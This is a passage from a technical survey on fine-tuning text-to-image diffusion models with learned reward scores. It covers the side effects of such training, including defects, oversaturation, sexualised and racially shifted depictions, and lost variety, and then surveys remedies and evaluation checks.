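| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.756 | 0.861 |

Faithfulness hardly changed in any of the runs with ordinary rewards. The measure can detect improvement, since it rose above 0.87 on the smaller model whenever the researchers added a reward for detecting defects. The ordinary rewards therefore most likely left deformities about as common as they were in the base model. This is still a failure, because the scores rose while a fault that any viewer would notice remained.

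The realism columns show a clearer side effect. Training on HPS made the smaller model's pictures more realistic and the larger model's less realistic. Hong and colleagues found that the vivid colours HPS favours often made images oversaturated and unrealistic. The smaller model's pictures may have been so poor that any push towards better-looking images helped, while the larger model mostly picked up the oversaturated colours. A reward that was safe on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next, as the covariance explanation also suggests.

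The test on 202 matched pairs shows which rewards were underspecified about structure and which were misspecified. Grounding DINO and ORM were mostly underspecified, since they produced many ties. The 53% for HPS is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample this size. At 42%, the LAION aesthetics predictor favored defective images more often than chance would usually produce, so it is probably mildly misspecified. But the researchers tested eight existing scores, and one of them could score this badly by chance.

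For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the detector Grounding DINO gave a clean picture and a defective one the same score, 0.9. ORM gave the clean picture 0.60 and the defective one 1.00, and HPS gave them 0.227 and 0.290. Training on Grounding DINO's scores would not have penalized the defect, and training on ORM's or HPS's would have reinforced it.

### How people look

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) examines how the person in a picture changes when an optimiser raises the picture's score under common reward models. The prompts put people in ordinary situations, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza".

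They kept the generator's weights fixed and changed the random noise it starts from. Their three generators turn noise into a picture in a single step, which makes it practical to carry the gradient of the score back to the noise. Each of 100 rounds of optimisation applies

ε ← ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p) ]

where ε is the noise, p the prompt, G the generator, R the reward model and η the step size. K is a term that regularises the noise. A positive λ raises the score, and a negative λ lowers it.

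A classifier then sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and the researchers counted every picture above the lowest level as flagged. Optimising PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. In the worst combination of generator and reward, the rise was 25 points. The classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the researchers also measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In example pictures, clothes disappear and poses become sexualised, although neither was requested in the prompts.

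PickScore is probably misspecified with respect to sexual content. The optimiser follows the gradient of the score, so a property unrelated to the score would not be expected to change consistently in one direction. Sexual content might still be a by-product of something else PickScore favours, such as a certain style of photography. A direct test would compare the scores of clothed and less clothed versions of the same picture, but the paper doesn't include one. The training data is a plausible source of the preference, since an earlier audit cited in the paper found child sexual abuse material in the collection that PickScore learned from.

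To measure effects on race, the researchers used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The generators rarely produced a varied set of people for these prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised each reward from that starting point. They classified each resulting image by comparing its CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender. The figures below therefore describe a person's appearance as measured by CLIP.

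| Reward | Black to White, score raised | Black to White, score lowered | White stays White, score raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 23.6% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 21.3% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 8.2% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 20.6% | 78.4% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 5.7% | 31.2% | 63.6% |
| Fine-detail score (no human data) | 10.4% | 7.8% | 90.3% |

Part of this effect might not come from the rewards. The researchers had searched for the starting noise, so it was unusual, and almost any disturbance could return the picture to the generator's default, which is often a White person. But lowering HPS also disturbs the noise, and it turned only 23.6% of Black subjects White, compared with 86.1% when the optimiser raised HPS. Most of the change therefore depends on whether the score is raised or lowered.

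The table also shows that reward models have different biases. With PickScore and the aesthetics predictor, lowering the score turned more Black subjects White than raising it did. PickScore had the worst effect on sexual content and one of the mildest on race, so a developer who switched rewards to avoid one problem could introduce the other. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of women into men, as classified by CLIP, and raising the CLIP score did so for more than 26%.

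Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of matched pictures that differ mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". If a designer wants a score to measure only quality and agreement with the prompt, a score that changes with race when the prompt doesn't mention race is misspecified. Some of the matched pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, but the same ranking appeared in several datasets, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one collection.

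Gender mattered most for occupations. Reward models tended to score male faces higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and female faces higher for jobs held mostly by women. The exceptions all favored male faces, which also scored higher for many jobs held mostly by women.

Noise optimisation shows how a score tends to change a picture, but not how much fine-tuning with that score would change a model. The optimiser can keep raising the score of one picture until the person in it has changed completely. A policy gradient makes some of the pictures a model already produces more common, and a developer can stop it early, so fine-tuning could produce a much smaller shift. It could also do more damage, because the new weights would affect everyone who uses the model, including people whose prompts were not used in training. The paper tested only one-step generators, which are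 trained to imitate slower models and may have biases of their own.

One fine-tuning experiment found an effect in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on ImageReward alone, the balance of skin tones got worse. They used a different generator and classifier, so their result supports the direction of the effect for ImageReward but is weak evidence of its size. For PickScore and sexual content, this work does not test whether the effects seen when optimizing the noise also occur when fine-tuning the weights.

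### Pictures that are meant to be unattractive

Preference models learn what most people like, which causes problems when a user asks for something else. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 ordinary captions. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blur or a gloomy mood. Generators then made a picture from each version of the caption, and a large vision-language model judged which picture better fitted the rewritten caption. Its judgments agreed well with those of humans (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

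One rewritten prompt asked for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, evoking loneliness and anxiety. HPSv3, a recent version of HPS, gave 11.89 to the picture that matched it and 14.56 to a more conventional picture of a bus. The table shows how often each scorer chose the picture that matched the rewritten prompt.

| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 96.5% | 0.888 |
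| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

Accuracy makes most of these scorers look better than they are, because the unattractive picture was the right answer in most pairs, and a scorer that always chose it would have high accuracy. AUROC corrects for this imbalance, and a value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. By that measure, HPSv2.1 is barely better than chance and HPSv3 is worse.

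Researchers built several of these preference models from networks like BLIP and CLIP, but BLIP and CLIP themselves outperformed all of the preference models, so the prompts were not too complicated for such networks. Preference training seems to have taught the models to score conventionally attractive pictures highly even when the prompt asks for the opposite.

This evidence also covers fine-tuned generators, including models trained with *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO*. Guo and colleagues measured how much the conventional quality of each generator's pictures dropped when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. A larger drop means the generator followed the request more fully. They scored the pictures with HPSv3 and with a second judge that rates each requested quality separately, without seeing the prompt.

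| Generator | Drop in HPSv3 | Drop in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| Flux Dev, trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 5.2 | 1.31 |
| The same, trained on detector checks | 4.9 | 1.26 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 2.8 | 1.12 |

Training on detector checks had little effect, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't specify how attractive a picture should be. Training on preference scores made both generators less likely to draw an unattractive picture when asked for one. For the Flux model trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, the rewritten prompt failed to produce a better-fitting picture than the original caption about 64% of the time. The model trained on PickScore made pictures that were prettier than requested, but they fitted the rewritten prompts about as often as the base model's did.

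Reward models also give real art low scores. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive generated images typically get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 artworks from a research collection scored below generated images, and some reward models scored them below even the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. The reward models learned mostly from photographs and generated images, so a shortage of paintings in their training data may explain part of the gap. Guo and colleagues argue that the cause makes little difference to an artist, because training an image model on the scores will discourage such styles either way.

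Whether the reward is misspecified depends on whom the generator serves. A company whose customers nearly all want attractive pictures may be content with a model that beautifies everything, and could argue that few people ask for blur and clashing colours. Guo and colleagues accept a default taste but say it shouldn't override an explicit request. Their test suggests that a model can have a default taste and still follow such requests. Nano Banana, a closed Google model, averaged 12.1 on HPSv3 with the ordinary captions and 2.7 with the rewritten ones, the largest drop of any model they tried.

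## Ways to limit side effects

### Adding the missing property to the reward

The most direct way to protect a property is to score it and add the score to the reward. In the example with four kinds of portrait, the reward is 1 for an old face, and training at β = 0.5 raises the greyscale share from 20% to 30%. Adding 0.27 to the reward for every colour picture keeps the greyscale share at 20%. Adding 0.5 instead lowers it to 14% and raises the share of old faces in colour from 57% to 71%. The total share of old faces drops only slightly, from 86% to 84%.

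The designer has to choose the weight of the extra term without knowing these percentages. McAllister and colleagues added PickScore to one tenth of their prompt-agreement score, so one point of PickScore counted as much as ten percentage points of agreement. Training on PickScore alone typically raises its average by about two points. If the agreement score were not divided by ten, a difference of two percentage points in agreement would cancel nearly all of that gain.

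A term's influence on the reward can change during training even when its weight is fixed. If the agreement score has a weight of 0.1, a picture with a PickScore of 22.0 and an agreement score of 90 gets a higher total than one with 22.6 and 70 (31.0 versus 29.6). Later in training, both pictures may match the prompt, with agreement scores of 99.3 and 99.9. That difference adds only 0.06 to the total, so PickScore determines which picture training reinforces.

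With the paired-image update, the combined reward did better than either part alone on outside measures of prompt agreement and human preference. Variety still fell, and benchmark scores for style and text rendering, which neither part of the reward targets, changed little.

Combining rewards worked less well for Hong and colleagues, who trained Janus-Pro on HPS and the detector Grounding DINO together. The scores improved more steadily than with one reward, but training stayed biased towards HPS, and the pictures were still oversaturated. Part of the reason may be that the detector often gives pictures the same score, and HPS alone then determines the direction of training, whatever the weights. Neither reward was designed to penalise oversaturated colours.

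### A reward for visible defects

Hong and colleagues had found broken structure under every other reward, so they added one that penalizes it, called ArtifactReward. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, using the question they had tuned on about 200 labelled images. The score is the probability of "no" when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. ArtifactReward correctly ranks the handbag and toaster pictures that HPS ranked in the wrong order, scoring the clean one 0.79 and the defective one 0.44.

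The table shows the grades GPT-4o gave on WISE before and after this term was added to each reward. The last row is for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, and the others are for the smaller version.

| Original reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Consistency with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.296 → 0.300 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.291 → 0.315 |
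| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.321 → 0.334 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.319 → 0.334 |
| HPS, larger model | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.416 → 0.426 |

Realism rose in every row. Aesthetic quality fell only where HPS was part of the reward, which suggests that the new term removed some of the vivid colour that HPS encourages. Whether that is a loss depends on the designer's taste. Despite the lower aesthetic quality, adding the new term raised the larger model's total score on the benchmark, which gives consistency the most weight, to 0.488. Training on HPS alone had lowered the total from 0.469 to 0.451.

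GPT-4o did the grading and Qwen supplied the reward, so these gains probably don't come from the quirks of a single judge. But ArtifactReward still scored the wrong picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. A long training run could reinforce whatever defects it misses, and the labelled images show only the faults that earlier models produced. Labelling another 200 pictures from the model in training would be an easy precaution.

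### Aiming for a frontier instead of a total

A weighted sum lets a large gain on one score offset a loss on another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training towards pictures that are better on several scores at once. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier. If three pictures score (7, 3), (5, 5) and (4, 4), the second dominates the third, and the first two are on the frontier.

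The method has three main steps:

1. Before training, the base model generates 50 pictures for each prompt, and the program finds the frontier among their scores.
2. During training, the model generates new pictures, and the program matches the dominated ones to frontier points so as to keep the total squared distance between their scores small. This kind of matching is called optimal transport.
3. Training carries the gradient of that distance back through the reward models and the last two denoising steps, as in DRaFT.

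In a later phase, the best pictures from the current batch replace the precomputed frontier. Like DRaFT, the method works only with differentiable rewards.

The precomputed frontier used by Ba and colleagues matters because it gives each prompt a target that the model has already shown it can reach, much as an age of 70 sets a target where "older" does not. They argue that other methods cause reward hacking by subtracting the reward from the same constant for every prompt, although prompts differ in the highest score they can reach. But the constant can't be the cause, because it disappears when the loss is differentiated.

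Researchers trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and counted how often its pictures beat the original model's on several scores at once. The first column covers ICT (prompt agreement) and HP (human preference). The other two columns add CLIP and HPS.

| Training | Better on both scores | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum on all four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
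| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If training had no effect on quality and the scores were independent, about 25% of pictures would be better on two scores by chance and about 6% on four. By that standard, the weighted sum achieved very little on ICT and HP together. The Pareto method did better, but it also dropped CLIP and HPS from the reward during training as unreliable. Only 43.6% of its pictures beat the original's CLIP score, so more got worse on that measure than got better.

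The human ratings are more convincing because they don't depend on any of these scores. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto method to the original model 76% of the time, to the weighted sum 80%, and to training on HP alone 61%. Finding the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer. The comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of the frontier from the benefit of removing two weak rewards.

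### Staying near the base model

A KL penalty applies to every change in the model's output, so the designer doesn't have to list the properties to protect. However, it also penalizes the changes the designer wants. In the portrait example, raising the share of old faces from 45% to 86% adds 0.37 to the divergence even if nothing else changes, and raising the greyscale share from 20% to 59% would add about the same. Increasing β to limit the effect of an error in the reward therefore also reduces the ageing.

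The penalty does little to prevent side effects that come from correlations in the base model, such as the one between old faces and greyscale. Keeping greyscale at 20% while making the faces older would increase the divergence by about 0.03, so the penalty is smaller if greyscale rises too. The reward must include colour for training to favour keeping it.

The penalty also does little to prevent a loss of variety. If 20% of a base model's pictures are greyscale, and the new model produces none but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is log(1/0.8), or 0.22, so the penalty is only 0.22β. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p_base ‖ p), would be infinite.

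Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, also point out that training estimates the penalty from the current model's own samples, so a kind of picture that has disappeared from those samples no longer produces a signal to bring it back. If the model now draws some kind of picture once in 10,000 tries, and each round has 864 pictures, only about one round in 12 will include an example.

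Mixing in the pretraining loss can limit side effects. Alongside the reward updates, the developer continues ordinary denoising training on captioned pictures, including kinds the model has stopped drawing. These pictures can also cover prompts outside the reward training, whereas developers usually compute the KL penalty only on the training prompts. The method takes extra computation and requires suitable data. A developer without the original data could use pictures from the base model, but either source also reteaches the model its old faults. McAllister and colleagues mention this as a partial remedy but don't test it, so its benefit for image models is less certain than that of the KL penalty.

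The strength of a penalty has to suit the model. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) added a KL penalty to DRaFT and tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 50. Stable Diffusion XL gave good pictures at a strength of 10. The smaller Stable Diffusion v1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down during training at the higher values. Each run took 32 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, so testing all eight strengths for one model and one reward takes 256 GPU-hours.

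### Does a KL penalty do more than stopping early?

Penalizing a language model for diverging from its base model may have much the same effect as ending training sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained policies on smaller reward models that imitated it. At a given divergence from the base model, adding a penalty did not measurably improve the score the large reward model gave. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

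Later evidence from image models is mixed. With McAllister and colleagues' paired-image update, a penalty preserved more variety but lowered prompt agreement and human preference, as stopping training early would also do. Liu and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it measures variety at equal reward. They trained two base models on two rewards, using a group-relative method with and without a penalty. In all four cases, the penalty preserved 2% to 9% more variety at equal reward on their main measure. At equal variety, the penalty gave higher reward in three cases and lower reward in one.

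The penalty also helped in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, where picture quality fell without it when the reward covered only object arrangement or text. This fits the distinction between errors in a reward and properties it ignores. A penalty can keep ignored properties stable while the model learns its task, whereas stopping early only limits how long they can change. If the reward favours a fault, both remedies reduce the fault but also reduce everything else the model learns from the reward. Gao and colleagues measured one overall score, so their test could easily have missed the benefit for ignored properties.

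A developer with enough computing power should therefore try a weak penalty and still watch for a point to stop.

### Choosing when to stop

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, since it only requires saving the model at intervals. It works when most of the reward's benefit comes before the damage becomes serious. Ba and colleagues give an example from training on CLIP alone. The table shows changes in the CLIP score and the HP score for human preference, relative to the original model.

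| Training steps | CLIP score | HP score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | −0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −4.38% |

Stopping training at step 300 keeps 90% of the final gain in CLIP score with less than a quarter of the final loss in human preference. The CLIP score is still rising at that step, so it can't be used alone to choose this stopping point.

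A developer needs at least one measure that isn't part of the reward. Each saved version of the model can generate pictures from the same prompts and starting noise, so that differences between the pictures come from training. The developer then looks for the last version before that measure falls or the pictures visibly deteriorate. Checking the versions just before and after it also helps, because a single version can make a run look much better or worse than it is. In the *Flow-GRPO* runs, strong stripes could disappear within five rounds.

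A vision-language model can do some of this checking. Ba and colleagues collected examples of mild, early damage for each of their reward models and used them to tell GPT-4o what to look for. On 200 test samples, its judgments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time. When it detected damage during training, the system removed the reward responsible and returned to an earlier saved version of the model. Each check cost $0.015, and together the checks made up about 0.4% of the training cost. However, this method may miss kinds of damage that the examples don't cover.

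The developer can also undo part of the training afterwards. Many runs leave the base model's weights alone and train a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Multiplying the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model partway between the base and the trained version:

θ = θ_base + α · θ_added

At α = 0.5, the model has half the weight change, but not necessarily half the effect. Trying another value requires no training. Jena and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, scaling the weight change is equivalent to penalizing the distance between the new and old weights. In their tests, scaling preserved less of the base model's variety than their best method did at similar rewards, especially with Stable Diffusion XL.

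Neither remedy helps when a side effect grows at the same rate as the wanted change. For example, if the model makes more greyscale pictures as the faces look older, no earlier version of it will produce old faces and still make as many colour pictures as the original.

### Keeping the pictures varied

Higher rewards usually come with less variety, so methods should be compared at the same reward or the same variety. Jena and colleagues argue that the usual ways of preserving variety give up too much reward because they restrain all denoising steps equally. The early steps mostly determine a picture's composition, and the later ones add detail. A method should therefore restrain the early steps most to preserve variety in composition.

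Their annealed importance guidance (AIG) does this after training by mixing the predictions of the two models at each step:

prediction = γ(t) · base model + (1 − γ(t)) · trained model

The weight γ starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The base model therefore determines the composition, and the trained model finishes the picture. In a study with more than 1,500 votes, 36 participants found these pictures more varied and of higher quality than those from the trained model alone, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well. The models were trained with DRaFT and no penalty, which removed much of their variety, so the improvement may be smaller for a model trained more cautiously. Each picture also takes longer to produce because both networks run during the mixed steps.

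A simpler option may be to turn off classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needs guidance to make good pictures before reward training. But McAllister and colleagues found that, after reward training without guidance, the model matched its prompts about as well as the guided base model, with similar variety and more detail. Training with guidance improved prompt agreement further but reduced variety and produced a recognisable high-contrast look.

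DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, protects variety during training. It makes three changes to a group-relative method:

- **Which pictures it trains on.** The model generates twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt. Training keeps a cluster of similar ones, which tends to exclude pictures with extreme rewards.
- **Noise in the prompt.** The program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, most strongly in the early denoising steps. This increases variety when used during training, but adding it only afterwards had no noticeable benefit.
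- **A bonus for being different.** Each picture earns extra reward for its distance from the others in its group.

As in *DanceGRPO*, the program normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, here as A + λ · A_bonus. It also caps the bonus, because broken or noisy pictures can differ greatly from the rest and would otherwise get the largest bonuses.

The bonus can change which policy is best, although the paper claims it can't. In the paper's formula, the intermediate terms cancel and leave a bonus for the finished picture. Suppose picture A earns 1.0, picture B earns 0.9, and the distance between them is 1. Without the bonus, always drawing A is best. A model that draws each half the time averages 0.95 in reward and 0.5 in distance, so it scores higher once λ, the bonus's weight, is above 0.1. A designer who wants variety should welcome this, but it means that λ sets a trade-off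 between variety and the main reward. In the experiments, large values of λ slowed progress on the main reward.

The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore are below. Liu and colleagues compare variety at equal reward and reward at equal variety, so the columns in a row may describe different saved versions of the model. Recall is the share of the base model's range of pictures that the trained model still covers. GARDO and DiverseGRPO are other recent methods for preserving variety.

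| Method | Variety | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 1.00 | 0.173 |
| Group-relative training | 0.376 | 0.07 | 0.735 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.08 | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.13 | 0.859 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.14 | 0.854 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.17 | 0.913 |

DRIFT kept 73% of the base model's variety, compared with 58% for ordinary training. This is a worthwhile gain, but the paper's largest figure, an 81% improvement, is for recall, where every trained model did badly. DRIFT's training bonus also uses the same distance measure as the variety score, so the result needs support from other measures. These mostly favour DRIFT, with a few exceptions in the tests on HPSv2.

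The method needs twice as many generated pictures and extra computation to compare them. It also suits only prompts with many good answers. If a designer wants particular proportions, such as equal numbers of men and women, a reward for the whole set is better than a general bonus for difference.

### Restricting where the picture may change

When an objective concerns only fine detail or one part of a picture, training does not need to change the rest. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) restricts training to the later denoising steps. The method adds enough noise to a clean picture to hide its details but not its overall structure, then has the model denoise it several times. It compares these versions by their reward, and DDPO updates the model only on the steps that produced them.

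They developed the method on a diffusion model for celebrity faces. Ordinary DDPO had raised its average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered around the one that had scored highest before training. They report that the restricted method produced more variety at similar average rewards for aesthetics and for both file-size goals. The method suits these rewards because a model can raise them by changing texture and colour. It would not suit a reward for placing a bench to the left of a bear, because the early steps determine where objects go.

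*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) restricts changes to regions of the picture instead. Its purpose is to correct local faults, such as a distorted hand or sexual content that nobody requested. For each training prompt, the base model's picture serves as a reference, and a map M marks the faulty area with 1 and everything else with 0. In simplified form, training maximises

r(x) − λ · ‖(1 − M) · (x − x_ref)‖²

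The second term penalises differences from the reference picture x_ref only outside the faulty area, so unlike a KL penalty, it does not penalise the wanted correction. The paper reports clear improvements in the marked areas and changes elsewhere that are usually too small to notice.

This protection depends on how accurately the map marks the area to change. If the map misses part of a distorted hand, training preserves the fault there. If it covers the whole person, the face can change as well. The method also assumes that the base model's picture is worth keeping outside the marked area. When the objective is to age the face in a portrait, the method could protect the background and clothes, but it couldn't ensure that the older face belongs to the same person. It also can't protect any part of the picture when the objective is a change of style or lighting, because that affects every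 pixel.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A fault remains because the reward doesn't score it | Add a score for that fault | The new score has blind spots and needs a suitable weight |
| The reward gives faulty pictures higher scores | Correct or replace the reward, and stop earlier until then | A KL penalty also reduces the wanted change |
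| An unwanted property increases along with the wanted one | Put the property in the reward | A KL penalty allows correlations already in the base model |
| Styles or stripes come and go between saved versions | Use a less noisy update or a weak KL penalty | A penalty needs tuning for each model |
| Colours or textures become steadily more extreme | Return to an earlier version or reduce the added weights | Some of the improvement is lost |
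| Pictures for the same prompt look alike | Use DRIFT, or let the base model handle the early steps | More computation during training or for each picture |
| Groups appear in the wrong proportions | Reward the whole set of pictures | Needs a classifier or example pictures |
| Results get worse for prompts outside the training set | Mix in pretraining data for those prompts | Little direct evidence, and old faults may return |
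| Composition changes when only detail should | Train only the later denoising steps | Can't correct the layout |
| Fixing one area changes the rest of the picture | Penalise changes outside that area | Needs an accurate map and a good reference picture |

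## Testing a model after its objective has been changed

Since a rising reward is poor evidence that the pictures improved, the developer needs other checks before releasing the model. It makes sense to run the cheapest first, because human judges don't need to evaluate a model that fails one of them.

### A second scorer

Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward for the prompt "four wolves in the park" and also scored its images with the LAION aesthetics predictor. The aesthetics score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They describe the damage as not severe, and the model still made good pictures after 20,000 scored images.

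The fall shows that the two scorers' ratings had begun to diverge, but not which scorer was right. The aesthetics predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it might well score a crowded picture of four wolves below an attractive portrait of one, even though the user asked for four. A drop like this is a reason to look at the pictures before drawing a conclusion.

In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on several training methods. They trained models on the LAION score, ImageReward or PickScore, saved a version every 50 steps, and scored each version with HPSv2. Methods without a KL penalty often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially after training on the LAION score. They attribute the LAION result to the fact that this reward does not depend on the prompt, and to the small set of animal prompts used with it.

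A rise in the second score is reassuring only to the extent that the two scorers' errors differ. Suppose each score is a picture's real quality plus an error, and that quality and both errors have the same variance across the base model's pictures. By the covariance rule, mild training on the first score raises real quality by half as much as the score. If the errors are unrelated, the second score also rises by half as much, matching the gain in quality. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score rises by 90% as much as the first, and the developer concludes that nearly all of the gain was real.

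Scorers can share errors because they use the same image features or because they were trained on similar human choices. The LAION predictor and PickScore both work from CLIP vectors, so neither can penalise a defect that leaves those vectors unchanged. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that five models trained on human preferences, including ImageReward, PickScore and two versions of HPS, are biased towards attractive faces. CLIP and the LAION predictor don't show the same pattern. Since several of the five began as CLIP models, the bias probably came from the human choices they were trained on. A developer who trained a model to make portraits using PickScore and checked them with HPS could see both scores rise only because the faces became more attractive.

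The same pair of scorers can still help detect other faults. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) finds that PickScore, unlike HPSv2, favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, so HPSv2 might catch a drift towards muted colours. Even with more data, a preference model still needs a different kind of check alongside it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about five million votes that doesn't explicitly measure whether a picture follows its prompt, so its developers added separate scores for that.

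### The same prompt and seed, before and after

A random seed is a number that fixes all the random draws a sampler makes, so if pictures from different points in training share a prompt, seed and sampler settings, the differences between them come from training. Black and colleagues show rows of such pictures in order of training. Unlike with an automatic score, a viewer can see the animals turn into cartoons without knowing in advance what to look for.

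Thirty pairs are enough to reveal a change that affects most pictures, such as missing backgrounds, but not to find rare faults reliably. A fault that occurs in 5% of pictures has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

Dai and colleagues quantify the comparison by computing the FID between the base model's pictures and the trained model's pictures for each prompt, then averaging over the prompts. The average measures how far the model has moved. If two versions reach the same reward, the one with the smaller distance is usually the safer choice. But the distance doesn't distinguish changes the designer wanted, such as an older face, from unwanted ones, such as a grey face.

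If the developer uses the same seeds both to compare saved versions and to choose between them, the chosen version may just happen to suit those seeds. McAllister and colleagues drew new prompts and seeds for every version when they measured the reward. They also generated new pictures for the test instead of relying on scores recorded during training, which the extra noise in the training sampler could have distorted. The developer can use matched seeds to look for changes and new seeds to confirm the result for the chosen version.

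### Prompts outside the training set

The aesthetic training by Black and colleagues carried over very well to 38 unseen animals and less well to 50 everyday objects, such as chairs and coffee cups. They present this as good news, which it is for the intended change. But if the switch to artistic drawings also spreads to coffee cups, which weren't in the training, the model becomes worse for users who want product photographs.

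Averaging over all the test prompts can hide which ones show harm. Dai and colleagues list HPSv2 scores from earlier papers for models trained on that score and tested on four kinds of new prompts.

| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | After DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | 0.2726 | 0.2673 |
| Concept art | 0.2661 | 0.2558 |
| Painting | 0.2666 | 0.2570 |
| Photographs | 0.2727 | 0.2093 |
| Average | 0.2695 | 0.2474 |

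Photographs account for over 70% of the total loss. This run evidently failed to optimise its reward at all, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of successful training. It still shows why a developer should report results for each kind of prompt separately.

The test set should include prompts close to the training prompts, prompts on unrelated subjects, and prompts that ask for the opposite of the new objective. For example, if a model was trained to generate older faces, testing it with "a girl on her first day of school" is more informative than generating another hundred portraits, because it shows whether the model can still generate a child's face. The test set can only reveal problems with the kinds of prompt it includes.

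### Variety for each prompt

A model that draws the same old man for every portrait prompt could pass all the checks so far. To measure variety, McAllister and colleagues generated four pictures for each of 3,200 prompts and compared all six pairs within each set of four. DreamSim, a network built to judge how similar pictures look to people, turns each picture into a vector e of length one, and the variety is the average over all pairs of

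‖e_i − e_j‖²

This is zero for two identical vectors. Comparing pictures within a prompt matters because pictures of wolves differ from pictures of toasters even when every wolf looks the same, so mixing prompts would hide a collapse.

Four pictures per prompt are enough for a good average over thousands of prompts but too few to judge any one of them. If a fifth of a model's portraits were greyscale before training, a set of four would contain none 41% of the time even without any training. Broken pictures can raise the variety score because they differ from everything else. Some loss of variety may be intended. A model trained to draw 70-year-olds should produce a narrower range of ages, so its variety is best compared with that of the base model prompted for a 70-year-old.

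### Counting what the reward leaves out

The developer next lists properties that the reward doesn't explicitly score, such as greyscale, deformed hands, nudity or the share of women, and measures them in pictures from both models. The list can come from the designer's original description and from anything odd in the matched pairs. Detecting smaller changes requires more pictures.

Suppose 2% of the base model's pictures have some fault, and the developer would want to know if training had raised that to 5%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two shares, the number of pictures needed from each model is roughly

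n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

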